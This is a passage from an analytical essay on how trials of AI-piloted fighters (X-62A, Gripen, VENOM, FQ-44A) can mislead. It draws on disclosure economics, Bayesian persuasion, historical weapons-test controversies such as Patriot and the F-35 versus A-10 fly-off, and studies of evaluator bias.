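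The 2025 Gripen flights came closest to a contest. Saab announced the first three that June. On the third, Helsing's agent Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D in a series of long-range engagements, and an airborne radar aircraft supplied extra data to both sides, according to The War Zone. The published accounts describe how the test team varied the conditions, but they do not give the number of engagements, the simulated hits or the tactics open to the Gripen D's pilot. Helsing estimated that the agent had built up about 50 years of flying experience in a few hours, but this measures simulated practice, not how well the agent fought. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that Saab owns 5% of Helsing, so Saab could gain from the agent's success as well as the aircraft's.

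In November 2026, Saab announced that it had flown its own agents on the Gripen E, and it again emphasised training, this time millions of simulated flight hours. Halldale Group's account mentions no opponent, number of flights or result, so a reader can't tell whether Saab's agents fly better than Centaur or whether they flew against an opponent at all.

DARPA's July 2026 announcement was about the converted F-16s, which belong to a project called VENOM. An agent controlled one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA describes how the conversion kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, but it mentions no opponent and gives no performance figures for the agent. Those omissions are natural in a release about a test aircraft, but they mean the flights don't yet add to the evidence on combat skill. DARPA plans to use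 the converted jets to test several agents, in fights beyond visual range and with more than one aircraft on a side.

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin issued separate statements about the X-62A's intercepts of a T-38 jet in April 2026. Lockheed Martin, which made both the AI agent and the infrared sensor that guided it, reported 27 intercepts in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). One of its executives said that the flights showed its AI working "effectively and reliably". The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no count. It says that the agent could use live sensor data to intercept a target, but it praises the test aircraft more than the agent, saying that the speed of the work proves the X-62A suitable for rapid experiments.

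Readers can't judge the agent's reliability because neither statement gives the number of intercepts it attempted or defines a successful one. If it succeeded in 27 out of 27 attempts, its true success rate is probably at least 87%, but if it needed 60 attempts, it succeeded only 45% of the time. Kohler reports that in the same month the Test Pilot School also integrated another company's agent on the X-62A and tested new safety rules, but doesn't name the company or say how the agent performed.

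Two FQ-44As flew together over the Nevada test range two weeks before the flight was announced. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, attributes the news to Shield AI, which makes the software. Καραϊωσηφίδης called the manoeuvres a dogfight in his headline, but Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, describes formation flying and tactics for use beyond visual range, which require a different skill from the turning fights of 2020 and 2023. None of the three reports leads with a result against an opponent. More realistic evidence may come from Emerald Flag, a large exercise that would let the Air Force test these drones alongside crewed aircraft, according to Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*.

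ASDNews' *Shield AI Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future CCA* (2026) describes an earlier test off California in which Shield AI's software flew two real target drones that defended patrol areas against computer-generated attackers. Using software opponents removes the worry that a human pilot might hold back out of politeness or to protect a career, but whoever writes the software can make the opponents easy to beat.

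The only openly reported AI victory in the air comes from China. Researchers at a military aerodynamics centre in Sichuan wrote in a Chinese journal that an AI agent had beaten a human in about 90 seconds, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. Both aircraft were small drones, and the human flew his from the ground. He put it into a dive, hoping the AI would follow and crash, but the AI waited for him to pull up and kept its advantage until the fight was called off.

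The Chinese team told outsiders more about the outcome than the X-62A's managers did, but the result is hard to apply to fighters. A person steering a small drone from the ground can't feel the aircraft move and may see much less than a pilot in a cockpit. The researchers also had an interest in the result, and wrote that an era in which AI would be king of air combat was on the horizon. Outsiders can infer little from one reported win about how many other fights the team staged. Copp wrote in 2024 that there was no sign China had found a way to test such AI outside a simulator, though the Sichuan experiment was a small exception if Flying describes it correctly.

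### How much to read into silence

Economists have a precise account of when silence should count as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each consider a seller who knows how good his product is and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie.

Suppose that AI agents' win rates across many programmes are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If every programme withheld its rate, the public would assume an average of 50%. Any programme with a rate above 50% would then gain by publishing it. Once those programmes have published, the silent ones average only 25%, so the programmes between 25% and 50% gain by publishing too. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain, so the public should take silence to mean a win rate at or near 0%.

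The argument fails if a programme may have another good reason for silence. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), analysed a similar case, in which investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news to give. Secrecy rules create the same uncertainty about combat trials. Let q be the chance that the rules would block publication whatever the score. A programme that is free to publish does so only if its win rate is higher than the rate the public infers from silence, which can be called s. The silent group then contains all the blocked programmes, which average 50%, and those free programmes that scored below s, which average s/2. Setting s equal to the average of the whole group gives:

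s = √q / (1 + √q)

If secrecy never blocks publication (q = 0), the public should infer a win rate of zero from silence (s = 0), as Grossman and Milgrom found. If secrecy blocks one programme in ten, the public should infer a win rate of about 24%. The inferred rate rises to 41% if it blocks half of them, and to 49% if it blocks nine in ten, when silence hardly changes what a reader already believed.

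For the X-62A, q is probably high, because air forces have an obvious reason to hide how well a new weapon fights, whether its scores are good or bad. It would be higher still if officials decided to classify the results before the first dogfight, because the score could not have influenced them. A later decision would be more suspicious, but the news reports do not say when officials decided.

Lockheed Martin's case is different because the company published the number of successes but not the number of attempts. A perfect record would have been good publicity, so there is some reason to suspect that the agent missed a few intercepts. But an enemy could learn more from a success rate than from a count of successes, so secrecy could explain this omission too.

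The model also assumes that readers notice the missing score and think about why it is missing. Someone who reads only that an agent "performed well" may never ask about the score, in which case a programme loses nothing by withholding a poor one.

### An honest report of a convenient test

Even if the programme published every score, it would still design the test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how much that control can help even someone who never lies or hides a result. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report all his findings to a judge. The same numbers apply to a programme that wants to sell AI agents to an air force.

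Suppose 30 out of every 100 agents are sound, meaning they would do their job in a war. The buyer knows this proportion but can't tell which ones they are, and he will buy an agent only if he is at least 50% sure it is sound. Without a test, he buys none. A perfect test would pass only the 30 sound agents, and he would buy them.

The programme can sell more agents with a more lenient test, one that passes every sound agent and 3/7 of the unsound ones. All 30 sound agents then pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A buyer who knows how the test works is 50% sure that any agent that passes is sound, and he buys all 60. The programme sells twice as many agents as it would with a perfect test, without misreporting anything.

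No honest test would let the programme sell more than 60% of the agents. The buyer's average confidence must still be 30% after the test, so the test can raise his confidence in some agents only by lowering it in others. The programme sells the most when he is certain that the failed agents are unsound and just confident enough, at 50%, to buy the rest. If a share P of the agents pass, then 0.5 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = 0.3, which gives P = 0.6.

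A more demanding buyer forces the programme to offer a stricter test:

| Test | Agents bought out of 100 | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Programme's best test, buyer needs 50% confidence | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Programme's best test, buyer needs 75% confidence | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The buyer who needs only 50% confidence gains nothing from the test. His threshold implies that he loses as much from a bad purchase as he gains from a good one, so 30 good and 30 bad purchases leave him no better or worse off than if he had bought none.

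Ordinary design choices can have a similar effect, even though nobody running a real trial works out that 3/7 of the bad agents should pass. Agents that would fail if an enemy jammed their sensors can pass a trial without jamming, as can agents that would cope. Giving the agent perfect data about its opponent, as in AlphaDogfight, removes a task that some agents would fail. These conditions favour the agent even if the designers chose them for safety or cost. The buyer may also be worse off than in the model, because he may not know how lenient the test was. If he thinks it was perfect, he will be certain that an agent that passed is sound, when it is just as likely to be unsound.

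Someone who wants the machine to fail can use the same method. Suppose that 70 out of 100 agents are sound, so the buyer would accept them all without a test. A hostile designer could set a test harsh enough to fail all 30 unsound agents and just under 30 of the sound ones. Any agent that failed would then have a slightly less than 50% chance of being sound, so the buyer would reject nearly 60 agents, almost half of them sound. A trial could have this effect if it demanded skills the buyer does not need.

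Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the programme reports every result, but a programme that controls both the test and the announcement can leave some out. Suppose the buyer still needs 50% confidence, but each agent may take the lenient test up to three times, with independent results, and the programme announces only whether it passed at least once. An unsound agent now passes with probability 1 − (4/7)³, or about 81%. About 57 unsound agents pass along with the 30 sound ones, so a pass should leave the buyer only 35% sure that an agent is sound, which is too low for him to buy. If he does not know about the repeat attempts, he will still believe the figure is 50% and buy all 87. The 27 intercepts are therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, which is missing, and one 90-second victory over a drone pilot is weak evidence about the next fight.

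## How can people help a weapon pass its trial without breaking the rules?

People who want a weapon to pass can make its target easier to find, or agree to rules that hurt the opponent more than the weapon. They can choose the kind of fight the weapon is best at, leave inconvenient runs out of the total, and count doubtful results as hits. They can do all of this without filing a false report, and they often have a good reason, such as safety or cost. American weapons tests and wartime assessments since the 1970s include documented examples, and most of these methods would also work in a trial of an AI agent.

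A human opponent can also help the machine by holding back, though the evidence for this is weaker. In one experiment, people worked slightly less hard against a faster robot, but none of them had a reason to want the robot to win.

### An easier target

In 1984 the US Army flew an interceptor into a target missile over the Pacific. This was the fourth test of the Homing Overlay Experiment and the first successful "hit-to-kill" intercept, according to an Army historical office in *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007). In 1993 a newspaper reported that scientists on the project had called the test rigged, and that the aim was to keep money coming from Congress. The Los Angeles Times repeated the allegation in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*.

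GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits in the first two tests, to mislead the Soviet Union, and had never told Congress. But the department dropped the plan before the third test, and the plan had not affected the outcome of the first two. The auditors also concluded that the hit in the fourth test was real. The collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target, and the interceptor had found it with its own infrared sensor rather than by following a homing beacon.

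However, the department had made the target easier to see in infrared. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and it found that officials had not misrepresented the experiment's performance. The hit showed that the interceptor could steer into an object it could see, but not whether it would have found a target of ordinary brightness. Officials had not told Congress about the enhancement, so legislators who were unaware of it had no reason to ask about this limitation.

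Later missile-defence tests raised a similar problem with decoys, which an attacker can release to hide the real warhead. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reports that the programme manager reduced the number of decoys in intercept tests because an independent panel recommended it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that has long criticised the programme, objected that later tests used decoys that were easy to distinguish from the warhead. Engineers often have good reason to begin with a simple test, but it is a problem when officials announce a "successful intercept" in the same words whether the target was simple or hard.

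In air combat, the nearest equivalent to a brightened target is an opponent whose position the AI agent receives as data, as in AlphaDogfight and the 2023 X-62A dogfights. Giving the agent a real sensor removes that advantage, but test staff could still make an infrared-guided agent look better or worse by choosing the target jet, the ground beneath it and the time of day. *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017) reports that in American air combat tests in 1977, all five designs for a short-range infrared missile had trouble telling fighters from the hot desert behind them.

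### Equal rules, unequal costs

Those 1977 tests, known as AIMVAL and ACEVAL, also show how a rule can favour one side by accident. The Air Force and Navy had asked for several different short-range missiles, and Congress ordered AIMVAL to make them agree on one. Pentagon analysts added ACEVAL to find out how many Soviet MiG-21s a new American F-15 or F-14 was worth. Pilots flying the small, cheap F-5E played the enemy.

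The instruments that tracked the aircraft covered a circle only 30 miles across. Officials therefore required the F-15 and F-14 crews to identify a target by eye before firing at it. The Air Force and Navy had bought powerful radars and a radar-guided missile largely so that crews would not have to get that close. The rule removed much of the expensive fighters' advantage over the F-5E. The Navy then fitted its F-14s with a television sight that let crews identify targets from farther away. The Air Force protested that this was unfair, but officials allowed it.

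In ACEVAL, the two sides' losses became closer to equal as more aircraft joined a fight. A few years later, a group of Pentagon critics called the Reformers used this result to argue for large numbers of cheap fighters, since one F-15 cost as much as four F-5s. Military officials answered that a war in Europe would require aircraft that could fight at night and in bad weather. An internal Pentagon report in 1981 called both tests "badly flawed".

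Officials wrote the identification rule to fit the fights onto the range, not to help the F-5. They also tried to be even-handed, with a Navy admiral as director and an Air Force general as his deputy. But Fino, an Air Force officer, found that people in his own service had urged colleagues to "explore feasible alternatives to show [the] F-15 in the best light", and he thinks the Navy probably did the same. These interests were present from the start, but the range's limits did more to shape the result.

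A similar rule applied in 2018 and 2019, when the Pentagon compared the new F-35A fighter with the A-10C, an older aircraft built to attack ground targets close to friendly troops. Because the F-35A could not easily exchange data with people on the ground, the pilots of both aircraft communicated with them almost entirely by voice, so the A-10C pilots could not make use of their good digital links. The War Zone's *A-10 Vs F-35 Close Air Support Flyoff Report Finally Emerges* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's operational test office admitting that this probably slowed the A-10C.

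The same thing can happen in an AI agent's trial. A minimum distance between aircraft applies to both sides, but it disadvantages the side that fights better close in. Removing a rule can also favour one side. In AlphaDogfight, neither side had to follow the limits on head-on gunshots, but only Falco had practised without them.

### A convenient kind of war

Congress had demanded the comparison because the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10C and many legislators doubted that the F-35A could replace it. The Air Force's chief of staff had called the idea "a silly exercise". The test team flew 69 sorties over desert ranges in California and Arizona, and the Pentagon's test office finished its report almost three years later. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted copy by suing the government.

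POGO's *F-35 and A-10 Close Air Support Flyoff Report* argues that the test's designers set out to make the F-35 look as good as possible. The targets sat in the open, where pilots could easily see them from high up. No troops manoeuvred on the ground, although protecting troops is the purpose of close air support. Most of the F-35 pilots had earlier qualified for the more specialised missions in the A-10 or another aircraft, so they were not typical of wartime F-35 pilots.

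The test office answered some of these criticisms. It said the ranges' safety rules kept ground forces out, and it wanted experienced pilots because the Air Force did not yet require F-35 pilots to train for those missions. It considered the test adequate for comparing the aircraft in "a limited set of operationally-representative conditions". According to Defense One's *The A-10 and F-35 competed in close air support tests years ago* (2023), the office said the lack of ground troops did not invalidate its conclusions, but accepted that a more representative setting might be needed. Defense Daily reports that the office's director told Congress in 2019 about day and night flights with moving targets and urban terrain.

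One choice, leaving out missions against dense modern air defences, favoured the A-10, because the F-35's stealth is meant to defeat those defences. The team justified this by saying that the A-10 was never designed for such missions and that other tests would cover the F-35's performance in them. POGO has an interest too, since its staff had lobbied for the comparison and against retiring the A-10. It argues that officials would have opened their report with a clear F-35 win if there had been one. But The War Zone notes that censors blacked out the first point of the summary, so outside readers can't tell what it was.

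The published text suggests that where defences were weak, the F-35 would need more sorties than the A-10 to attack the same number of targets. If the designers biased the comparison towards the F-35, they did not bias it enough to hide this result.

The choice of scenario probably matters even more for AI agents than for crewed aircraft, because an agent can practise one kind of fight billions of times. Suppose an agent wins 90% of fights in the scenario it trained for and 40% of all others. A trial that used only the familiar scenario would give it a 90% win rate. If one in five wartime fights resembled that scenario, its wartime win rate would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%, or 50%. The trial's designers could create this gap without meaning to, by telling every developer the starting positions a year in advance to make the contest fair.

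### Runs that never reach the total

Test staff discard runs for good reasons, such as a failed data link, a pilot starting at the wrong speed, or an airliner straying near the range. But people tend to look harder for a fault after a result they did not want. Suppose an AI agent and a human opponent are equally good and each wins 12 of 24 fights. If the staff find faults in four of the agent's losses and none of its wins, and discard those four fights, the agent's win rate rises from 50% to 60%. Staff who wanted the machine to fail could lower its win rate in the same way, and in either case every exclusion might be justified.

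In the F-35 comparison, the team was supposed to fly matched pairs of sorties, one by each aircraft under conditions as similar as possible. It departed from the approved plan, left out some sorties, and flew others without a match. The test office said the gaps "do not detract from the value of the data", but gave no further argument in the published part of its report. Without knowing why each sortie is missing, outsiders can't rule out that someone dropped sorties because of how they turned out, although the gaps are not evidence that anyone did.

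The Army's analysis of its Patriot missile, which it fired at Iraqi Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, had a similar gap. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that the project manager's detailed analysis accounted for only about 86% of the 159 Patriots launched. Crews usually fired two at each target, and they also fired at false targets, but the project manager's assessment did not give the total number of missiles fired. His deputy told the auditors that this number was irrelevant to how effective Patriot was. But a commander with a limited supply needs to know how many missiles it takes to stop one Scud.

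The officials who ran the 1977 air combat tests saw that some of their rules were distorting the results, but they were reluctant to change anything halfway through because Congress might accuse them of manipulating the test. They finished the flawed plan at a cost of $150 million. Following the plan protected them from the charge of choosing convenient runs, but it kept them from investigating the oddities they had found.

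This method is also easy to use in AI-piloted trials. A safety pilot can end a run early, and engineers can load new software between fights and count the earlier fights as practice. Starting again may be sensible, but it can still remove a loss from the record.

### Scoring after the event

The Patriot claims show how much scoring alone can change a result. They came from a war, not a trial, but the Army still had to decide which shots had worked. Its estimate of the share of Scuds destroyed fell from 100% during the war to 96%, then 80%, 70% and finally 52%, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992). The Army had high confidence in only 25%. The small assessment team came from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon, the missile's main contractor, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis.

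Davis examined the basis for the 70% figure. One source was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls to keep up with events. In several entries, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The manager told the auditors that he had never intended the spreadsheet as a measure of performance.

The other source was a draft report from an Army laboratory. The laboratory assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air unless someone found damage from it on the ground, but some units had not looked for damage. The laboratory's evidence came from one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached a site after people had filled in the crater and removed the debris.

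A simple calculation shows how much this assumption can do. Let k be the true share of warheads destroyed, and let f be the chance that searchers find the damage from a warhead that got through. The recorded share is then:

recorded kills = k + (1 − k)(1 − f)

If Patriot destroyed 25% of the warheads and searchers found 40% of the explosions from the rest, the share recorded as destroyed would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. If it destroyed none and searchers found only 30% of the explosions, the recorded share would also be 70%. These search rates are invented, but they show that a poor search could have produced the Army's figure without any dishonesty.

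The missile's own computer added to the confusion by logging a "probable kill" whenever a Patriot exploded near the point where it had calculated the target would be. According to the Army, the fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to destroy the target.

The Army's defenders made some good points. Officials told the committee that they had collected the best data they could in a war. The project office said it had noticed the weaknesses itself, had not sent the briefing to Army headquarters for approval, and had begun a new assessment. The best-known critic, Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), relied heavily on television footage in which Patriots seemed to miss by hundreds of metres, but experts told GAO (1992) that such footage was not reliable enough to show hits or misses. Another witness argued that Israeli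 and Saudi cities would have suffered far more damage if most of the warheads had exploded.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could say precisely how well Patriot had done. It found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16%. The evidence could not settle whether Patriot had succeeded in the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations thought that many of those who had repeated the early claims, probably including the President, did not know they were false. It blamed the original errors mainly on the confusion of war, misleading computer signals and the lack of thorough searches. Even so, all these errors made Patriot look more successful, and the people who could have corrected them earliest worked for the programme.

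Patriot was not the only case. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), which reviewed the same war, found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had made many overstated or unverifiable claims about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* examined seven missile-defence flight tests and found that the responsible office had inaccurately described some results of four. For one of those four, the Army correctly said that a cooling system had worked but wrongly said that the flight had proved the value of a protective cover.

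Outside reviewers can make the same mistake. According to the Fox News report *GAO*, the auditors found that the Pentagon, two contractors and a review team from MIT had all exaggerated the success of a 1997 test of a missile-defence sensor. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the programme had stopped using that hardware more than four years earlier, but did not address the claim of exaggeration.

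Sometimes people agree on what happened in a test but disagree about whether to call it a success. In a missile-defence test in 2006, the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow and did not destroy the warhead. The Missile Defense Agency recorded a hit but not a "warhead kill", and counted the test as a success. The Union of Concerned Scientists did not, because the purpose of such an interceptor is to destroy the warhead.

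An AI-piloted trial would avoid much of Patriot's trouble, because computers on an instrumented range record where each aircraft was and when it fired, so nobody has to search a desert for debris. But these records don't show what a simulated missile would have done. In 1977 the Air Force insisted that its F-15 would survive hits better than the Navy's F-14, and the Navy insisted the opposite. Officials ended the argument by scoring both as if they were F-4s, the older aircraft that both were replacing. Instruments also help only if officials use them. In most of the F-35 comparison, pilots dropped no real weapons, and officials judged hits from cockpit video and participants' self-reports.

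### Opponents who are there to teach

Unlike a missile-defence test, a trial of an AI fighter depends on how hard a person fights back. Air forces have plenty of pilots who have played the enemy, but much of their experience in that role comes from training, where winning is not the goal.

Some pilots, often called aggressors, specialise in imitating a likely enemy's tactics, while others play the enemy for a day. In an early lesson, an instructor may hold a steady turn so a student can practise getting behind him. In a larger exercise, planners may tell the adversary pilots which formation to fly, what weapons to simulate and how strongly to react to an attack. A pilot who abandons the plan and wins by surprise may spoil the lesson, because losing in a way that teaches the other side something is often part of the job.

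Engineers developing an AI agent also need an opponent who does the same thing each time, so that they can compare two versions of the software. An adversary pilot who flies the requested pattern is helping them honestly. But the runs become misleading if someone later counts them as victories, as could happen with the X-62A's intercepts of the T-38.

The habit could also affect a trial in which the opponent is supposed to fight freely. A pilot used to serving someone else's training plan might not try a manoeuvre that nobody discussed beforehand, or might stop a losing fight once the lesson seemed clear. He would probably think he was being professional and not realise he was holding back. This risk is plausible, but no study has measured how often it happens in AI trials.

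The 1977 tests suggest that the habit is not fixed. Officials let pilots on both sides invent new tactics, and the F-5E pilots made full use of this freedom. Fino reports that neither side could keep an advantage for long, because the other soon found a counter. An F-15 pilot claimed the tests had advanced air combat tactics by at least five years. Some observers complained that the tactics had become too elaborate to be realistic, but the officials thought the intense competition made the fights more realistic.

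An AI agent whose software stays fixed during a trial cannot learn new tactics as human pilots can. A short trial, or one with an opponent who flies only set patterns, could end before pilots learn to counter the agent's tactics.

One analyst of the 1977 results concluded that human factors affected the outcome more than five times as much as variables such as the number of aircraft on each side. The analysis was unofficial and covered fights between people, and an agent's flying varies less from day to day than a pilot's. But if something similar is true of AI trials, a programme could change the score more by choosing and briefing the human opponent than by changing the aircraft.

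### Competing with a robot for money

A person may also try less hard simply because the machine is good. In 2019, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, tested this with 60 people, each working opposite a robot arm. In every two-minute round, the person and the robot separately counted how many times the letter G appeared in strings of 20 characters, and placed a block in the bin marked with the right number. The researchers set the robot's speed at random, so that its score ranged from about 5 to 45, and offered a prize of between 10 cents and $3.80. The person's chance of winning the prize was:

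p = (human score − robot score + 50) / 100

Each extra point therefore raised the person's chance by one percentage point, however fast the robot was. Someone who cared only about the expected money and the effort of earning it should have worked equally hard against a slow robot and a fast one.

People scored slightly lower against faster robots. Raising the robot's score from 5 to 45 reduced the human score by an average of 1.72 points, or 8.4%. Chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large (p = 0.002). The size of the prize had no detectable effect. People also liked the faster robot less and felt less capable, even though the task never changed.

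The researchers had predicted the drop from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their model, people compare the outcome with what they expected, so someone with a good chance of the prize would be badly disappointed to miss it and has more reason to keep working. If losses count twice as much as gains, a small increase in p, the chance of winning, is worth 2p times the prize times the size of the increase. A person who scores 20 against a robot that scores 10 has p = 0.6, so one more point, which raises p by 0.01, is worth 2.4 cents when the prize is $2. Against a robot that scores 40, p is 0.3 and the same point is worth 1.2 cents. Under the model, a bigger prize should also strengthen the effect, but the experiment did not find this, so loss aversion may not be the right explanation.

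One participant reported working less hard against a fast robot because they thought the effort would gain less, which was not true under the formula. Another reported trying hardest when the odds were worst.

An 8.4% drop could matter in an even fight. As an illustration, suppose a pilot and an AI agent are equally good, each one's performance varies from fight to fight with a standard deviation of 20%, and the better performance wins. If the pilot's performance drops 8.4%, his chance of winning each fight falls from 50% to about 38%, and his chance of losing five in a row rises from about 3% to 9%. But the participants were students doing a dull task, and the robot did nothing to interfere with them. A fighter pilot in front of his colleagues has more reason to keep trying, as Banger seems to have done.

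A person may also care less about letting down or being outdone by a machine than by another person. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine*, found that people who worked in sequence with robots performed worse than people who worked with other people, for the same pay. But they worked with the robots, not against them, so the result only hints at how a pilot would fight an AI.

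### When the opponent gains from the machine's success

In the 2019 experiment, every point the robot scored reduced the person's chance of a prize. Some human opponents in a combat trial are in a different position, because their unit or employer benefits if the machine does well. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, ran the experiment again with 60 new participants and changed the formula so that the robot's points raised the person's chance:

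p = (human score + robot score) / 100

In the second experiment, a faster robot no longer discouraged people. They scored slightly higher when the robot was faster, but the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two experiments was clearer, at 0.066 human points for each robot point (standard error 0.023). People also liked the robot more when it did well, whereas in the first experiment they had liked it less.

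This might seem reassuring about pilots who have a stake in the machine's success. But participants in the second experiment could not help the robot by slacking, since their own points and the robot's both counted in their favour. In a dogfight, the pilot can win only if the machine loses. Let q be his chance of winning, which rises with his effort. Suppose that winning is worth a to him, in pride and reputation, and that a win for the machine is worth b, through his unit's success or his next posting. His expected reward is:

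aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q

Extra effort benefits the pilot only if a is greater than b, and the benefit shrinks as b rises. A pilot with a small stake in the programme and a great deal of pride would still fight hard. A pilot who had little to lose from defeat and expected a good posting if the programme succeeded would have a reason to lose. Nobody in either experiment was in that position, so the experiments provide little evidence of how people would respond.

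Evidence from actual trials does not fill the gap. The shots that Banger passed up have a more ordinary explanation. The programmes behind the X-62A and Gripen flights have released too little for outsiders to tell whether the human pilots fought hard, flew a set pattern or lost deliberately.

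## How much do interests and expectations bend evaluators' judgement?

Combat trials have produced almost no data on evaluator bias, the systematic gap between what evaluators record and what happened. But researchers have measured it in medicine and in court, and a few experiments have tested how readily people follow an AI's advice on a military task. In these settings, interests and expectations usually shift subjective scores modestly, and occasionally by a lot. They seem to matter less when evaluators have little to interpret. If air combat is similar, a biased scorer could change the result of a close contest but would be unlikely to make an even one look one-sided.

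### Two assessors for the same patient

The cleanest measurements come from medical trials in which two people assess each patient. One knows whether the patient received the new treatment, while the other is blinded, meaning the organisers withhold this information. Because both assess the same patients, a consistent difference between their assessments is probably due to that knowledge.

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial they calculated odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure under the new treatment by the odds under the old one, so a lower number favours the new treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the new treatment's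 benefit, with odds ratios 36% lower than the blinded assessors' (ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

In a typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment's effect. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients on the old treatment, but 35% fewer among those on the new one.

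The same arithmetic applies to shots. Suppose an AI agent and a human opponent each take 100 shots, and 50 of each side's shots would have hit. A scorer who counts six of the agent's misses as hits changes only 3% of the 200 verdicts, but raises the agent's odds of a hit to 56 to 44, which is 27% higher than the human's.

Bias also affects ratings on a scale. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), by the same team, pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors rated it 0.23 higher (0.06 to 0.40), an exaggeration of 68%. The worst case was a trial of two fillers for facial wrinkles, in which the doctors who had treated the patients saw more than three times the benefit that blinded investigators saw. Earlier work had found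 that raters using this trial's scale agreed closely, so agreement between raters does not protect against bias when they all know which treatment they are judging.

The blinded investigators in the wrinkle trial worked from photographs, while the doctors examined the patients in person. In the six trials where both kinds of assessor used the same procedure, the gap was only 0.09 standard deviations and could have been zero. Some of the average gap may therefore come from differences in procedure, such as judging a photograph instead of a patient. Comparing a pilot's judgement from the cockpit with a scorer's judgement from the replay would have the same weakness.

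The bias does not always favour the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some conscientious assessors, knowing that people expect them to be too generous, overcompensate and mark the new treatment down. A scorer who works for an AI agent's manufacturer might do the same to protect his reputation.

### Why a larger study found no average effect

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) drew on far more data and reached a different result. The study, called MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials that ask the same medical question. Within each meta-analysis, the team compared trials with and without blinding. For subjective outcomes reported by observers, the ratio of the odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), which means there was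 no clear difference on average. Hróbjartsson was also on this team, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups.

Both results can hold mainly because MetaBLIND compared different trials, with different patients and staff. Blinded trials may also differ from unblinded ones in size, care and the kind of treatment they test, and any of these differences could hide an effect of blinding or create a false one. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, but only one at a time. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) adds that researchers may be more likely to use blinding where they expect bias to be a problem, in which case the unblinded trials would be the ones that needed it least.

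An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. If unblinded assessors multiplied the odds ratio by 0.8 in half of all trials and by 1.25 in the other half, the errors would cancel exactly, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but every trial would still be wrong. If an air force buys an AI agent based on a single trial, opposite errors in other trials don't correct that trial's result.

The two results also overlap. The 2012 interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96 and MetaBLIND's from 0.86 to 1.18, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both. Pitre and colleagues combined three reviews, covering 83 trials that had used both kinds of assessor, and obtained a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), an exaggeration of 14%.

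Some comparisons between trials do find a difference. In *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which covers 224 trials of dental and other oral treatments, the benefit looked 0.19 standard deviations larger when patients and assessors were not both blinded. The most reasonable reading is that assessors who know which treatment they are judging exaggerate its benefit modestly on average, and that the amount varies a great deal between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommended that researchers keep using blinding.

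### Experts who thought they knew their client

The medical assessors may have hoped for a good result, but nobody had hired them to support one side. Expert witnesses in American courts usually work for the prosecution or the defence, so they are a better guide to how an employer's interest can affect judgement.

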